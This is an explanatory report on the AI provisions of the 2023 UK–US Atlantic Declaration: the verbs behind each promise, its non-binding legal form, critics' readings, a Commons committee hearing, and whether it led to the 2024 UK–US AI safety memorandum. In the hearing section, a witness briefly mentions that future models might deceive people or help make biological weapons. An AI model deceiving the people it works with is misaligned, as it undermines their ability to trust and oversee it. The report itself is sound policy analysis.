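# The June 2023 UK–US Atlantic Declaration and its AI safety provisions

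## What the Declaration is and what it says about AI

The Atlantic Declaration is a joint statement on economic cooperation that President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced at the White House on 8 June 2023. Most of the document is a five-part action plan, known as ADAPT, which mainly covers supply chains, export controls, clean energy and defence trade. Artificial intelligence takes up one full paragraph and a few lines elsewhere, in which the two governments promise to work together on the safe development of AI and the United States backs an AI safety summit that Britain had announced the day before.

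The Declaration came during Sunak's first White House visit as prime minister, according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Sunak vow to stick together on Ukraine* (2023). Britain had no free trade agreement with the United States. The 2019 manifesto of Sunak's Conservative Party, quoted in the BBC's *What Sunak's Atlantic Declaration is* (2023), had set a target of covering 80% of British trade with such agreements within three years, "starting with the USA". When a BBC reporter asked at the leaders' press conference whether the Declaration was an admission of failure, Sunak answered that "specific, targeted measures" would bring people benefits sooner, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023). The two countries reached a trade deal in 2025, which BritishAmerican Business' *UK US Economic Prosperity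 Deal One Year Progress Review* (2026) describes as a platform for later negotiation, not a comprehensive free trade agreement.

Heads of government had meanwhile begun to discuss AI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak had met those three executives in Downing Street earlier in May, and had discussed AI with the other leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, at their meeting in Hiroshima.

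On 7 June, with Sunak in Washington, the British government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the experts' warning of the week before and gives the summit's purpose as getting governments, companies and researchers to agree on measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. The Declaration followed a day later and added an American promise to attend the summit Britain had already announced.

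British officials used the terms "frontier systems" and "frontier AI labs" in that announcement without defining "frontier". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of June 2023 is far from the frontier in late 2026. Model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do and what harm it could cause. For example, an evaluator might give a model a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes.

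### The five parts of the action plan

The White House's *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023) contains the full American text. The AI passages in the UK government's version, *The Atlantic Declaration*, are the same apart from spelling. The declaration opens with a preamble on the alliance and its challenges, among which the governments name Russia and China. The action plan then runs as follows.

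1. Part 1 covers joint research, private investment and exchanges of skilled people in semiconductors, quantum technologies, AI, telecommunications and synthetic biology.
2. Part 2 aims to bring the two countries' export controls, investment screening and sanctions closer together and to make technology supply chains less fragile.
3. Part 3 deals with data and digital policy, and contains both a commitment in principle to a "data bridge" for transfers of data between the countries and the main paragraph on AI.
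4. Part 4 opens negotiations on critical minerals for electric vehicles and launches a partnership on civil nuclear power.
5. Part 5 concerns defence trade, biological security and space, and includes Biden's plan to ask Congress to treat Britain as a "domestic source" under the Defense Production Act, which would let British firms receive US government investment on American terms.

Senior representatives of the White House and Downing Street are to meet twice a year ("biannually") to advance the plan. The plan as a whole has no other follow-up procedure.

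### The AI passages in order

The Declaration uses a mixture of "intend to", "will" and "commit", and how firm a promise is depends a good deal on its verb. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in texts that they do not mean to be binding, and to use "should", "intend to" and "expect to" instead. American lawyers also recommend avoiding "will", because in US practice the word does not rule out a legal commitment. British lawyers use it freely. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions* (2024), Jeremy Hill, a treaty lawyer and consultant to the British foreign ministry, gives "will" as the ordinary non-binding substitute for "shall", and "commitments" as the substitute for "obligations".

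The Declaration first names AI in part 1; the preamble mentions only "emerging" and "disruptive" technologies. The governments write that they "will develop and deliver a shared workplan on critical and emerging technologies", using existing channels such as their science and technology agreement and their standing dialogue on technology and data. This is the only promise with a date that covers AI cooperation between the two countries. The workplan is "to be updated and taken forward within the next twelve months" (by June 2024). This wording leaves it unclear whether a plan already existed, and the governments could arguably have met the deadline by revising a draft. They also did not specify what the workplan should contain on AI.

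The Declaration then lists first activities for each technology under the words "we intend to explore". The AI entry comes last and is the least detailed, with a single phrase about accelerating cooperation, focused on the "safe and responsible development of the technology". Most of the other entries are more concrete, though they are hardly binding either. The telecommunications entry includes joint research projects on 5G and 6G, the synthetic biology entry includes a joint workplan, and the semiconductor entry includes research collaboration "beginning in the next twelve months".

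The main AI paragraph, in part 3, begins with both governments recognising that AI could transform their societies and that government has a role in unlocking the opportunities and reducing the risks. It then repeats the phrase from part 1 about accelerating cooperation almost word for word, but changes "we intend to" to "we will". The change may not mean much, since the sentence still gives no date and no way to measure whether cooperation has accelerated.

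Next, both governments "welcome" work under way in the OECD (whose members are mostly rich economies), the United Nations, the Global Partnership for AI (an intergovernmental forum), the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU), the international standards organisations, and the Hiroshima AI Process (the G7's talks on AI). This wording expresses approval but does not oblige them to do anything. The governments add that they see "the need to go further", but do not say how far or in which of these bodies.

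The sentence on the summit is more definite than the text around it. The United States welcomes Sunak's plans for the summit "and commits to attend at a high level", a promise by one named government to do one thing within the year, which anyone could later check. "High level" could mean the president, the vice-president or a cabinet secretary. The governments say the summit is meant to drive quick international action to make the most advanced AI safe and secure, including "exploring" measures for assessing and tracking the risks. A day earlier, the British government had written that participants would "agree" such measures. The difference may be a drafting accident, but the wording the United States endorsed is weaker than the British wording.

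The paragraph ends with a description of American policy that includes no promise to Britain. The United States "has taken strong action to promote responsible innovation" and is working on a comprehensive approach to AI with companies, researchers, civil society and allies.

The last passage concerns privacy enhancing technologies, or PETs, which are methods for analysing data, or training an AI model on it, without exposing individual records. For example, one method trains a model on several hospitals' data while each hospital keeps its own records. The governments "intend to launch" a collaboration on PETs that would help them "train responsible AI models" while protecting privacy, but they give no date. This is the only AI passage in which they mention a technique, though its subject is privacy and data use rather than the dangers that concerned the signatories of the extinction statement.

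| Promise | Who makes it | Verb | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared workplan on critical technologies, AI among them (part 1) | Both | "will develop and deliver" | "updated and taken forward" by June 2024 |
| Faster cooperation on safe and responsible AI (part 1) | Both | "intend to explore" | None |
| The same cooperation (part 3) | Both | "will accelerate" | None |
| Support for work at the OECD, UN, G7 and other bodies (part 3) | Both | "welcome" | None |
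| Backing for the AI safety summit (part 3) | United States | "welcomes" | None |
| Attendance at the summit "at a high level" (part 3) | United States | "commits" | The summit, in 2023 |
| Collaboration on privacy enhancing technologies (part 3) | Both | "intend to launch" | None |

The Atlantic Declaration sets aside no money for AI and names no AI research project. It does not require any company to submit a model for testing or either government to test one, and it creates no new AI body. The £100 million for an expert taskforce on safe AI and the £900 million for computing capacity cited that week were for British programmes and appear only in the British announcement of 7 June.

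Other parts of the Declaration name specific bodies and deadlines. The two governments "commit to set up" a Strategic Technologies Investor Council within twelve months, and it first met at the White House in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Atlantic Declaration Action Plan*. They also plan a standing committee on nuclear energy, with commitments to deliver by the end of 2023. One plausible reason the Declaration covers AI in less detail is that Britain's taskforce was new and the United States did not yet have a government AI safety institute to partner with it.

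### The legal form

The Declaration is a joint statement, one of the less formal ways for governments to record a shared intention. A treaty, by contrast, binds its parties under international law. In Britain the government must lay a treaty that needs ratification before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it. A memorandum of understanding, the form the two governments chose for AI safety in April 2024, normally records political commitments between named participants, often with a signature block and a paragraph on how it comes into effect and how either side can end it. British ministers need not even notify Parliament of one, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. A joint statement usually has even fewer formal provisions. The Declaration sets out what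 the two leaders agreed, but includes no terms for coming into effect, settling disputes or withdrawing.

A document's label does not decide whether it is binding, however. The State Department warns in its guidance that the United States has entered into memorandums of understanding that it considers binding. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting conclusions on non-binding agreements, which it describes as written agreements that do not in themselves create rights or obligations under international law. The chair of its drafting committee, Rolf Einar Fife, explained in June 2026 that the committee had made the participants' intention central to the test. Where the participants have not stated their intention, *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026) says that lawyers should weigh all the elements of the case together.

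The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) sets a more detailed American test. An international agreement requires an intention to be legally bound and language precise enough for someone to judge performance. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of wording that is too vague. A missing signature, final clause or date of entry into force may also count as evidence that the governments did not mean to bind themselves. The current text dates from October 2023, four months after the Declaration, so it is a better guide to how American officials reason than to the rule in force at the time.

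By that reasoning, the Declaration is clearly a political statement and not a treaty. "Accelerate our cooperation on AI" is about as vague as the regulation's example. The Declaration has no final clauses or date of entry into force, and it never uses "shall". It does lack an express statement that it is not legally binding, which careful drafters often include. The promise to attend the summit is specific enough for a treaty, but it is still only a political commitment because it appears in a political statement.

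Because the Declaration was non-binding, it also did not need approval from Parliament or Congress. Congress had voted in 2022 to require reports on important non-binding instruments as well as binding agreements, but the State Department began to apply that law only in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Even under the new rules, officials will usually not submit a document that records the general outcome of a meeting with foreign counterparts if they publish it within 30 days. A later president or prime minister could drop any of the AI promises without notice.

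### Whether the leaders signed it

Many accounts say Biden and Sunak signed the Declaration, but the evidence is mixed. In the text, the two countries "are announcing" it. At the press conference, Biden spoke of "releasing a new plan", and Sunak said that "we have agreed the Atlantic Declaration". The UK government also used "agreed" in its press release that day, *UK and US launch first-of-its kind economic partnership*. Its website classifies the document as a "policy paper", and the entry there, *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), uses the verb "announced".

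News reports from the same day disagree, sometimes within one agency's output, about whether the leaders signed the Declaration. Reuters' *UK's Sunak, Biden to focus on deepening economic ties at White House* (2023) says they "released" it, while the Cyprus Mail's near-identical *Sunak, Biden sign new US-UK agreement on clean energy, AI* (2023) says they "signed" it. When Biden visited Downing Street on 10 July, Sunak recalled the White House meeting "where we signed the Atlantic Declaration", according to the White House transcript. The White House's own summary of that day's talks, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), says the leaders "launched" the Declaration in June.

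The official American collection of presidential documents includes a note under the text that an original "was not available for verification". This does not prove that nobody signed one, and Sunak was there and may have signed something. But neither official version carries signatures, and the only evidence for "signed" is one later remark by Sunak and press reports that contradict each other, so "announced" is the safer verb. The choice has little legal significance, since governments routinely sign non-binding documents too. In Hill's list of paired terms, "signed" is the non-binding term and "done" is its treaty counterpart.

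## How the governments and their critics read the AI promises in 2023

Sunak and Biden presented the AI promises as the start of a joint effort to decide how the world should handle the technology. Many critics saw them as a substitute for a missing trade deal, and others doubted that a country of Britain's size could lead such an effort. Most of the argument took place in the roughly five weeks between Sunak's flight to Washington and a House of Commons hearing on 11 July 2023.

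### What the two leaders claimed

"The U.S. and the U.K. are the world's foremost democratic AI powers," Sunak told reporters on 8 June, according to the American Presidency Project transcript. The word "democratic" excludes China. A day earlier, the UK government had ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China. In a BBC interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* (2023), Sunak based his claim on the number of British AI companies, the investment in them and the quality of British research. He also argued that leaving the EU had given Britain the freedom to regulate AI "more quickly and flexibly".

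Biden talked more about values. He promised joint research to keep the future "fundamentally aligned with our value set in both our countries", then promised to stop countries with other values from using British and American inventions for military or intelligence purposes. Before the talks, he had told Sunak that AI was "something you know a lot about" and asked for his views, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023).

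At the news conference, Biden said the United States was looking to Britain to lead an effort that autumn to bring nations together and work out how to deal with AI. The heads of AI companies had told him they worried about the technology "getting out of hand", and he wanted everyone "on the same page". He added that the governments wanted watermarks on everything AI produces, though he admitted he was overstating it. The AI passages of the Declaration do not mention watermarks.

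In *PM signs pact with Biden as hope of trade deal vanishes*, the Guardian's Peter Walker took Biden's remarks as support for Sunak's idea that Britain could host an AI regulator. That reading seems generous. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* reports that Sunak brought three proposals to Washington: a summit, a global watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Only the summit appears in the Declaration, and it arguably required the least from Washington.

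Laura Barrón-López of PBS NewsHour asked Sunak how regulating AI would go any differently from the world's efforts on climate change, and what the two countries were doing to protect elections from AI-generated disinformation. Sunak did not mention elections in his reply. He said that he and Biden were "aligned in wanting to discuss with other countries what those guardrails should be". He treated COP, the annual UN climate conference, as a model to copy, saying that governments meet there to cut emissions, raise money and share research, and that AI needed "that same spirit of urgency" because it was advancing faster than people had expected.

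Urgency is a good reason to start talks, but it does not explain why governments would keep their promises. The climate conferences also rest on a treaty, unlike the Declaration.

### The missing trade deal

The most common criticism was that Sunak had failed to secure a trade deal, which had little to do with AI itself. According to The Spectator Australia's *Is AI all it's cracked up to be?* (2023), Sunak could not get a trade deal and seemed to have decided that "securing something on AI is the next best thing". DW's *UK-US* (2023) describes the Declaration as a "watered-down version" of a trade agreement. David Lammy, the opposition Labour Party's foreign affairs spokesman, accused the government of failing to deliver the deal in its manifesto and of failing to win better treatment for British carmakers under the Inflation Reduction Act, the American law that subsidises clean energy and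 electric cars. His statement, which appears in HuffPost UK's *Sunak Hails 'Atlantic Declaration' Despite Abandoning UK-US Free Trade Deal* (2023), does not mention AI.

Sunak's reply, which he gave reporters on the way to Washington, was that a free trade deal is "not your only tool in the tool kit" (The Washington Times, 2023). At the news conference, he defended targeted measures and pointed out that trade between the two countries had grown by about 20% the year before. His reply is fairly strong on AI safety, since a conventional trade agreement deals mainly with tariffs and market access and would probably have done little about dangerous AI models.

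The BBC's reporter, Chris Mason, also asked Biden why he would not agree to a full trade deal. Biden gave no reason. He spoke briefly about critical minerals, then spent most of his answer on AI. His warmest words about British leadership on AI came while he was avoiding a question about trade. This lends some support to the suspicion that AI was a substitute for a trade deal, although Biden may have been sincere.

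Ted Bromund of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, blamed Washington more than London. In *In UK Relations, Biden Administration Substitutes 'Declarations' for Action*, Bromund (2023) wrote that the United States loves a "vague, open-ended commitment to do nothing in particular". His example was a UK–US dialogue on small and medium-sized firms, which had met six times without any result he could identify. He argued that other governments change their policies in exchange for access to the American market, and that Biden's talks would produce nothing because he would not offer more access.

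This argument is reasonable for tariffs but weaker for AI safety, where two governments can both gain from sharing what they learn about a model, and neither has to make trade concessions.

Business groups were friendlier but also cautious. BritishAmerican Business (2023), a transatlantic trade association, welcomed the Declaration but warned that it "signals intent rather than actual agreement on any of these issues". Its chief executive, Duncan Edwards, listed closer collaboration on AI among the outcomes still needed before companies would see any value.

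### Whether Britain could lead

On the same flight, reporters asked Sunak whether his plans for AI diplomacy were realistic. He replied that "this midsized country happens to be a global leader" in the technology, according to Michigan Public's *In his 1st White House visit, Rishi Sunak talks Ukraine, AI* (2023). Mujtaba Rahman of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw "something of a scramble" for influence and expected it to be very hard. The EU was also a leader on AI and had already made agreements with American officials. Bloomberg noted that Britain was absent when American and EU officials met in Sweden in May to discuss rules for AI.

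Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, made a more detailed case the day before the Declaration in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023). The United States and the EU had just launched three expert groups to carry out their joint AI roadmap from December 2022, he wrote, and it was unclear what Britain could add. Britain's own plan, a white paper published that March, relied on broad principles. Japan had taken a similar approach since 2019, and Britain's data protection regulator had criticised the white paper. Sanchez-Graells suspected that Sunak wanted to steer global standards in favour of British AI companies.

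His argument was weaker when he dismissed the danger. He wrote that experts were united in putting the risk of AI wiping out humanity at "close to zero", but Hinton, Bengio and many other researchers had signed the extinction statement a week earlier.

American companies were another source of doubt. The Economist's leader *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023), which the investment research firm RSMR (2023) reprinted, called Britain "a smallish place" and argued that American dominance in technology draws away capital, people and ideas. It added that no cloud-computing giant had yet chosen Britain as its base for the computing power that large models need.

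Sunak's own evidence of British strength also relied on American companies. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June, he announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. This was more specific than anything about AI in the Declaration, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American and Google owns DeepMind, so it depended on the goodwill of American-owned companies. Concern about dependence persisted, and Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) questions a strategy that rests on closeness to the United States alone.

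In the same speech Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The Declaration contains no such ambition. In an interview for *New UK–US pact puts data and AI regulation front and centre* (Heshmaty, 2023), Adam Rose, a partner at the law firm Mishcon de Reya, pointed out that the Declaration avoids the term "AI regulation" and is "short on detail", but he credited the two governments with recognising that any approach had to be global. Chris Holder of the law firm Bristows was more hopeful and thought the Declaration could help the AI industry worldwide if it began to bring countries together.

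Joe Jones, research director of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, offered probably the best answer to the objection about Britain's size. In *The Atlantic Declaration: Data bridges, privacy and AI* (2023), he argued that Britain and the United States might be closer to each other on how to govern data and AI than either was to the EU, though people often dismiss the UK–US relationship as less important than either country's relationship with the EU. On this view, Britain could be useful to Washington without being large. Jones also read the Declaration as a White House endorsement of Britain's "comprehensive and balanced" approach to AI. The Declaration uses that phrase only in a passing clause about how the summit fits with British policy, so it is modest evidence of American support.

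Phoebe Li and Javier Ruiz Diaz agreed that British and American policy were converging, and they were uneasy about it. In *The Atlantic Declaration Action Plan (ADAPT)* (2023), a commentary for the Centre for Inclusive Trade Policy, a British academic centre, they wrote that Britain was drifting from the EU's more cautious approach towards the American model. They complained that the main terms lacked definitions and that governments had not done enough to include civil society, citing reports that both governments had tried to keep civil society groups out of the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

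### The Commons hearing

The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee questioned four witnesses about the Declaration on 11 July. Much of the session dealt with minerals, defence and data, according to the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, took most of the questions on AI.

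Birtwistle was more optimistic about British leadership than most of the outside critics. He said Britain was "quite well positioned to set the pace and tone" because the EU had chosen detailed rules and the American federal system made governance hard to implement. He thought Britain was ahead in AI assurance, the practice of testing and auditing models, especially before release. But he said it would first need a credible system at home, which meant filling gaps in its framework, finding time in Parliament for new powers, and funding regulators properly.

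He also made a better argument for the AI promises than either leader gave at the White House. He explained that international cooperation could help even before anyone had written binding rules. The most powerful models come from a few multinational companies, and governments would find it easier to win commitments from them if most major economies had the same expectations.

The committee's chair, Darren Jones, asked whether the United States would really sign up to international obligations that might affect American industry. Birtwistle called this "a really core question" but did not predict an answer. He feared that the summit would limit "AI safety" to extreme future risks. He called "frontier AI" a nebulous term and said that companies seemed keen to discuss regulating systems that did not yet exist, while people were already using models with known gender biases to sift job applications.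 He accepted that future models might deceive people or help to make biological weapons, but called these concerns "quite speculative". By contrast, Sunak's adviser Matt Clifford had warned in June that within two years AI could help to create biological weapons or launch cyberattacks that would "kill many humans", as Bloomberg reported.

Birtwistle also objected to the prominence of companies in the UK government's announcement of the summit, which quoted executives from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty but no civil society groups. He acknowledged that officials had engaged more with such groups since then.

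Ian Lavery, a Labour MP, asked about China, which then seemed unlikely to attend the AI summit. Birtwistle said that managing the most extreme risks would be much less effective unless every country able to build systems that pose them followed the same rules. This is hard to reconcile with Sunak's idea of leadership by "democratic AI powers". Emily Jones, a professor of public policy at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, suggested quiet technical talks with China, which would be less likely to provoke hawks in Washington.

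Emily Jones used the data bridge to show how much the Declaration left for the governments to do. British ministers would have to decide whether American privacy protections were good enough, and the US government would have to extend those protections to British citizens under an executive order. She expected both steps by the end of the year. The AI promises set up no comparable legal steps.

Zeno Leoni of King's College London warned that a non-binding arrangement could still have force. Speaking about defence supplies, he said that American expectations could turn into pressure, as they had when Britain debated whether to allow equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. He expected British leaders to go along "even if it is not binding".

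At the end the chair asked for marks out of ten, where zero meant "all words" and ten meant a substantive change in the trading relationship. Emily Jones gave the Declaration two, and said she would give the data bridge six or seven once it was in force. Chris Rogers, a supply chain analyst at S&P Global, gave about three, and Leoni put it in the middle. Birtwistle said it was "closer to 10 than it is to zero", given how little global coordination on AI existed. His answer is not really comparable with the others because he was judging AI cooperation rather than trade, and against a very low baseline.

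The chair said the committee would probably return to UK–US relations later in the year, but it does not appear to have published a report on the Declaration.

### Where the readings part

The disagreement is over whether the AI promises caused anything that would not have happened without them, and whether they could last without being binding. Birtwistle's high mark makes most sense if the promises did cause something new, but Britain had announced the summit before the Declaration, and the companies' offer of access to their models was a separate promise to Britain. On whether the promises could last, Andy McDonald, a Labour MP on the committee, worried about the effect of a future American election, while Leoni expected a Republican administration to change tactics more than strategy, at least towards China. By March 2025 both countries had new governments, and a British minister described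 a "case-by-case approach" to the Declaration's initiatives in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *USA* (2025).

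## Did the Declaration lead to the 2024 memorandum on AI safety?

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, less than ten months after the Declaration. Senior officials later counted the memorandum among the Declaration's results. Most of the evidence suggests that it resulted instead from the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the two government institutes founded around it. The Declaration probably played a small part by committing the United States early to a summit that Britain had already announced.

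### The American promise and the summit

Biden repeated his "strong support" for the summit when he visited Downing Street on 10 July 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with President Biden of the United States* (2023). In September, British ministers gave Parliament the summit's date, location and five objectives. One objective was to find areas for joint research on AI safety, "including evaluating model capabilities", as the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) records. That objective is closer to the 2024 memorandum than anything in the Declaration.

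The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A week earlier, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) had announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would represent the United States on the second day. The White House's *ICYMI* adds that Harris was to join two sessions. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke on the first day. By sending a vice-president and a cabinet secretary, the United States kept the Declaration's most definite AI promise, which was to attend at "a high level".

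Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, reported the results to the House of Commons a week later. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union had signed a joint statement on AI risks. Donelan (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, gave more weight to an agreement on testing of models by a government body before release, calling it "truly a game changer". Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, pointed out that every commitment was voluntary and asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan did not answer directly, but said that a law would take about a year to pass, while the next set of models would arrive within six months.

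### Two institutes in one week

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had launched in April 2023, two months before the Declaration. On 26 October, Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that Britain would turn this work into "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He argued that only the developers were testing their models for safety, and that governments should not leave them "marking their own homework". He launched the institute as the summit closed on 2 November, with the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, still in charge.

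Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) lists the institute's tasks, including writing guidelines and benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and carrying out evaluations such as red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

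Accounts differ on where the American idea came from. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) ties the institute to the executive order on AI that Biden had signed two days earlier, which gave the department new duties. The National (2023), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described Washington as "imitating" Sunak's announcement of the week before. Both explanations could be true, since the order created work for such a body and Britain had just supplied a name and a model, but neither involves the Declaration.

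The plan for the institutes to work together dates from the same two days. Raimondo told the summit on 1 November that the US institute would establish a formal partnership with the British one, as Sandle and Holton reported for Reuters. That afternoon Sunak met Harris in Downing Street and welcomed the new institute, which would work "closely alongside" Britain's, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023). Neither Downing Street's account of the meeting nor the White House fact sheet mentions the Declaration.

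### The terms of the memorandum

Donelan travelled to the United States to sign the memorandum with Raimondo, and the partnership took effect immediately. The next day, the British government published a note that "summarises key elements" of the document. Neither government appears to have published the full text, so it is unclear how long the memorandum lasts, how either side can leave it, or whether its opening paragraphs cite the Declaration. Donelan reported the signing to Parliament on 16 April, though British practice did not require her to. Her statement largely repeats the note's list of activities and adds no terms.

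According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to build an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that their methods should be compatible. Specifically, they intend to:

- develop a shared approach to model evaluations, including the methods, infrastructure and processes behind them;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
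- collaborate on technical research into frontier AI, partly to bring the two countries' policies closer together;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information "across the breadth of their activities", within national laws, regulations and contracts.

The two governments also say they remain committed to developing similar partnerships with other countries and intend to work with other governments on international standards for safety testing.

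The joint test is the only item that specifies a number, and it is modest. A single test of a publicly accessible model, which people outside the company can already use, would fall well short of the pre-release testing that Donelan had praised in November. It would also be easier to arrange, because the institutes would need less help from the developer.

The reference to contracts could seriously limit information sharing. A developer that gives one institute early access to a model may insist on confidentiality, and the institute could then need the developer's permission to tell its counterpart what it found. The note does not explain how the institutes would handle such cases.

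### What the memorandum added

| Subject | Declaration, June 2023 | Memorandum, April 2024 (from the British summary) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The two governments, with no AI body named | The UK and US institutes |
| Model evaluation | "Exploring" ways to evaluate and monitor risks, as an aim of the summit | A shared approach and at least one joint test |
| Research | Faster cooperation on safe and responsible AI | Technical research on frontier AI |
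| Staff | General plans to help skilled people move between the countries | Possible exchanges between the institutes |
| Information about AI | No specific promise | Sharing across the institutes' work, within law and contracts |
| Other countries | Support for work at the OECD, UN, G7 and other bodies | Similar partnerships, and work on testing standards |
| Privacy enhancing technologies | A planned collaboration | Not mentioned |
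| Deadline | June 2024, for the shared technology workplan | None mentioned |

The memorandum's language is no firmer than the Declaration's. The summary uses "intend to" for almost everything, while in the Declaration the two governments promise that they "will accelerate" cooperation on AI. But the memorandum is far more specific, and almost all of the detail was new. It names the bodies that will do the work, and an outsider could find out whether they had tested a model together.

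### Whom the governments credited

When they announced the memorandum, both governments credited the Bletchley summit. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo called the signing "the culmination" of the commitment she had made there. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes the memorandum as "following through on commitments made at the AI Safety Summit", and Donelan's statement in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) uses nearly the same words. British officials began their summary note with the announcements of November 2023 and described the memorandum as a more detailed basis for the partnership. None of these four documents mentions the Declaration.

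The four documents do not mention the Declaration, but this is not conclusive. Ministers like to credit their own recent work, and Donelan had hosted the summit while Raimondo had made the pledge. However, officials did credit the Declaration in other fields. When a new UK–US dialogue on sanctions first met in July 2023, they said in a statement that it had "delivered on the 2023 Atlantic Declaration commitment". The British government also cited the Declaration four days after its release, when announcing a biological security strategy. *Atlantic Declaration Progress Review* (Lentini, Adam and Edwards, 2023), the first progress review by BritishAmerican Business, includes both examples. Different departments handled those subjects, which may explain some of the contrast. Even so, if the memorandum had resulted from the Declaration, at least one of the four documents would probably have mentioned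 it.

The best evidence for a connection comes from 21 May 2024, when senior officials met at the White House to review the Declaration. The national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Tim Barrow, chaired the meeting. According to the White House, the group "welcomed the progress made to date on delivery", and its examples included the AI safety memorandum. The UK government published almost the same text. Both governments therefore regarded the memorandum as part of what they had promised in June 2023, and it fits the promise to accelerate cooperation on AI.

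But the memorandum could have fulfilled a promise without being caused by it. The officials were reporting on their own plan and had good reason to be generous about what they counted as fulfilling it. Their list also included the data bridge, which the two governments had already made a goal before the Declaration, at the first meeting of their technology and data dialogue.

*An Opportunity Not to be Missed*, BritishAmerican Business's one-year review (Lentini, Adam and Edwards, 2024), is also generous, listing the memorandum as progress on two of the Declaration's sixteen commitments. One is collaboration on priority technologies, and the other is the AI safety summit and American attendance at it, which the two governments had already delivered five months before they signed the memorandum. The review matches each commitment to later events, which is a sensible way to track delivery but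 cannot show what caused those events.

*Trade agreements* (Oppong-Asare, 2024), a later Cabinet Office answer from November 2024, lists five "key achievements" of the Declaration, including the data bridge and the investor council, but omits the memorandum. The omission is weak evidence against a connection, because the question asked about seven specific subjects, which did not include AI safety.

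### How many reviews took place

The May 2024 meeting is the only one of the promised twice-yearly reviews on record. Sunak and Biden agreed in July 2023 to hold the first in October, but there appears to be no public record that it happened. BritishAmerican Business's December 2023 review reports no such meeting, and in June 2024 Lentini and colleagues called the May meeting the "first ADAPT meeting".

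On a twice-yearly schedule, about three reviews would have been due by the time Biden left office in January 2025. In March 2025 an MP asked what progress the new Labour government had made on the action plan since July 2024. According to Parallel Parliament, Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty listed a meeting of the nuclear energy committee in August and a second meeting of the investor council in November, but no general review.

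The timing weakens the case that the Declaration led to the memorandum. The only recorded review cannot have prompted the memorandum, because it took place seven weeks after the memorandum was signed. The other channels that might have carried AI work forward were not visibly active. As of June 2024, Lentini and colleagues had found little visible progress on the shared technology workplan, which was due that month. The technology and data dialogue, one of the forums meant to produce the workplan, had not held its second meeting, which was originally planned for the first quarter of the year. They also found no progress on the privacy technology project. Officials may have done more in private, but nothing public suggests that they used the action plan to prepare the memorandum.

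### What would probably have happened without the Declaration

Without the Declaration, the UK institute would almost certainly still exist, since Britain had set up and funded the taskforce behind it before June 2023. The summit would have gone ahead too. The United States would probably have sent someone, because many of the companies under discussion were American and the other G7 governments were working on the subject. China sent a delegation without having promised Britain that it would attend.

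It is less certain that the vice-president would have gone anyway. Biden had publicly promised high-level attendance, beside Sunak, almost five months ahead, so sending a junior official would have been embarrassing. His early backing may also have helped Britain persuade other governments to come, since its formal talks with them began only on 4 September. Both effects are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

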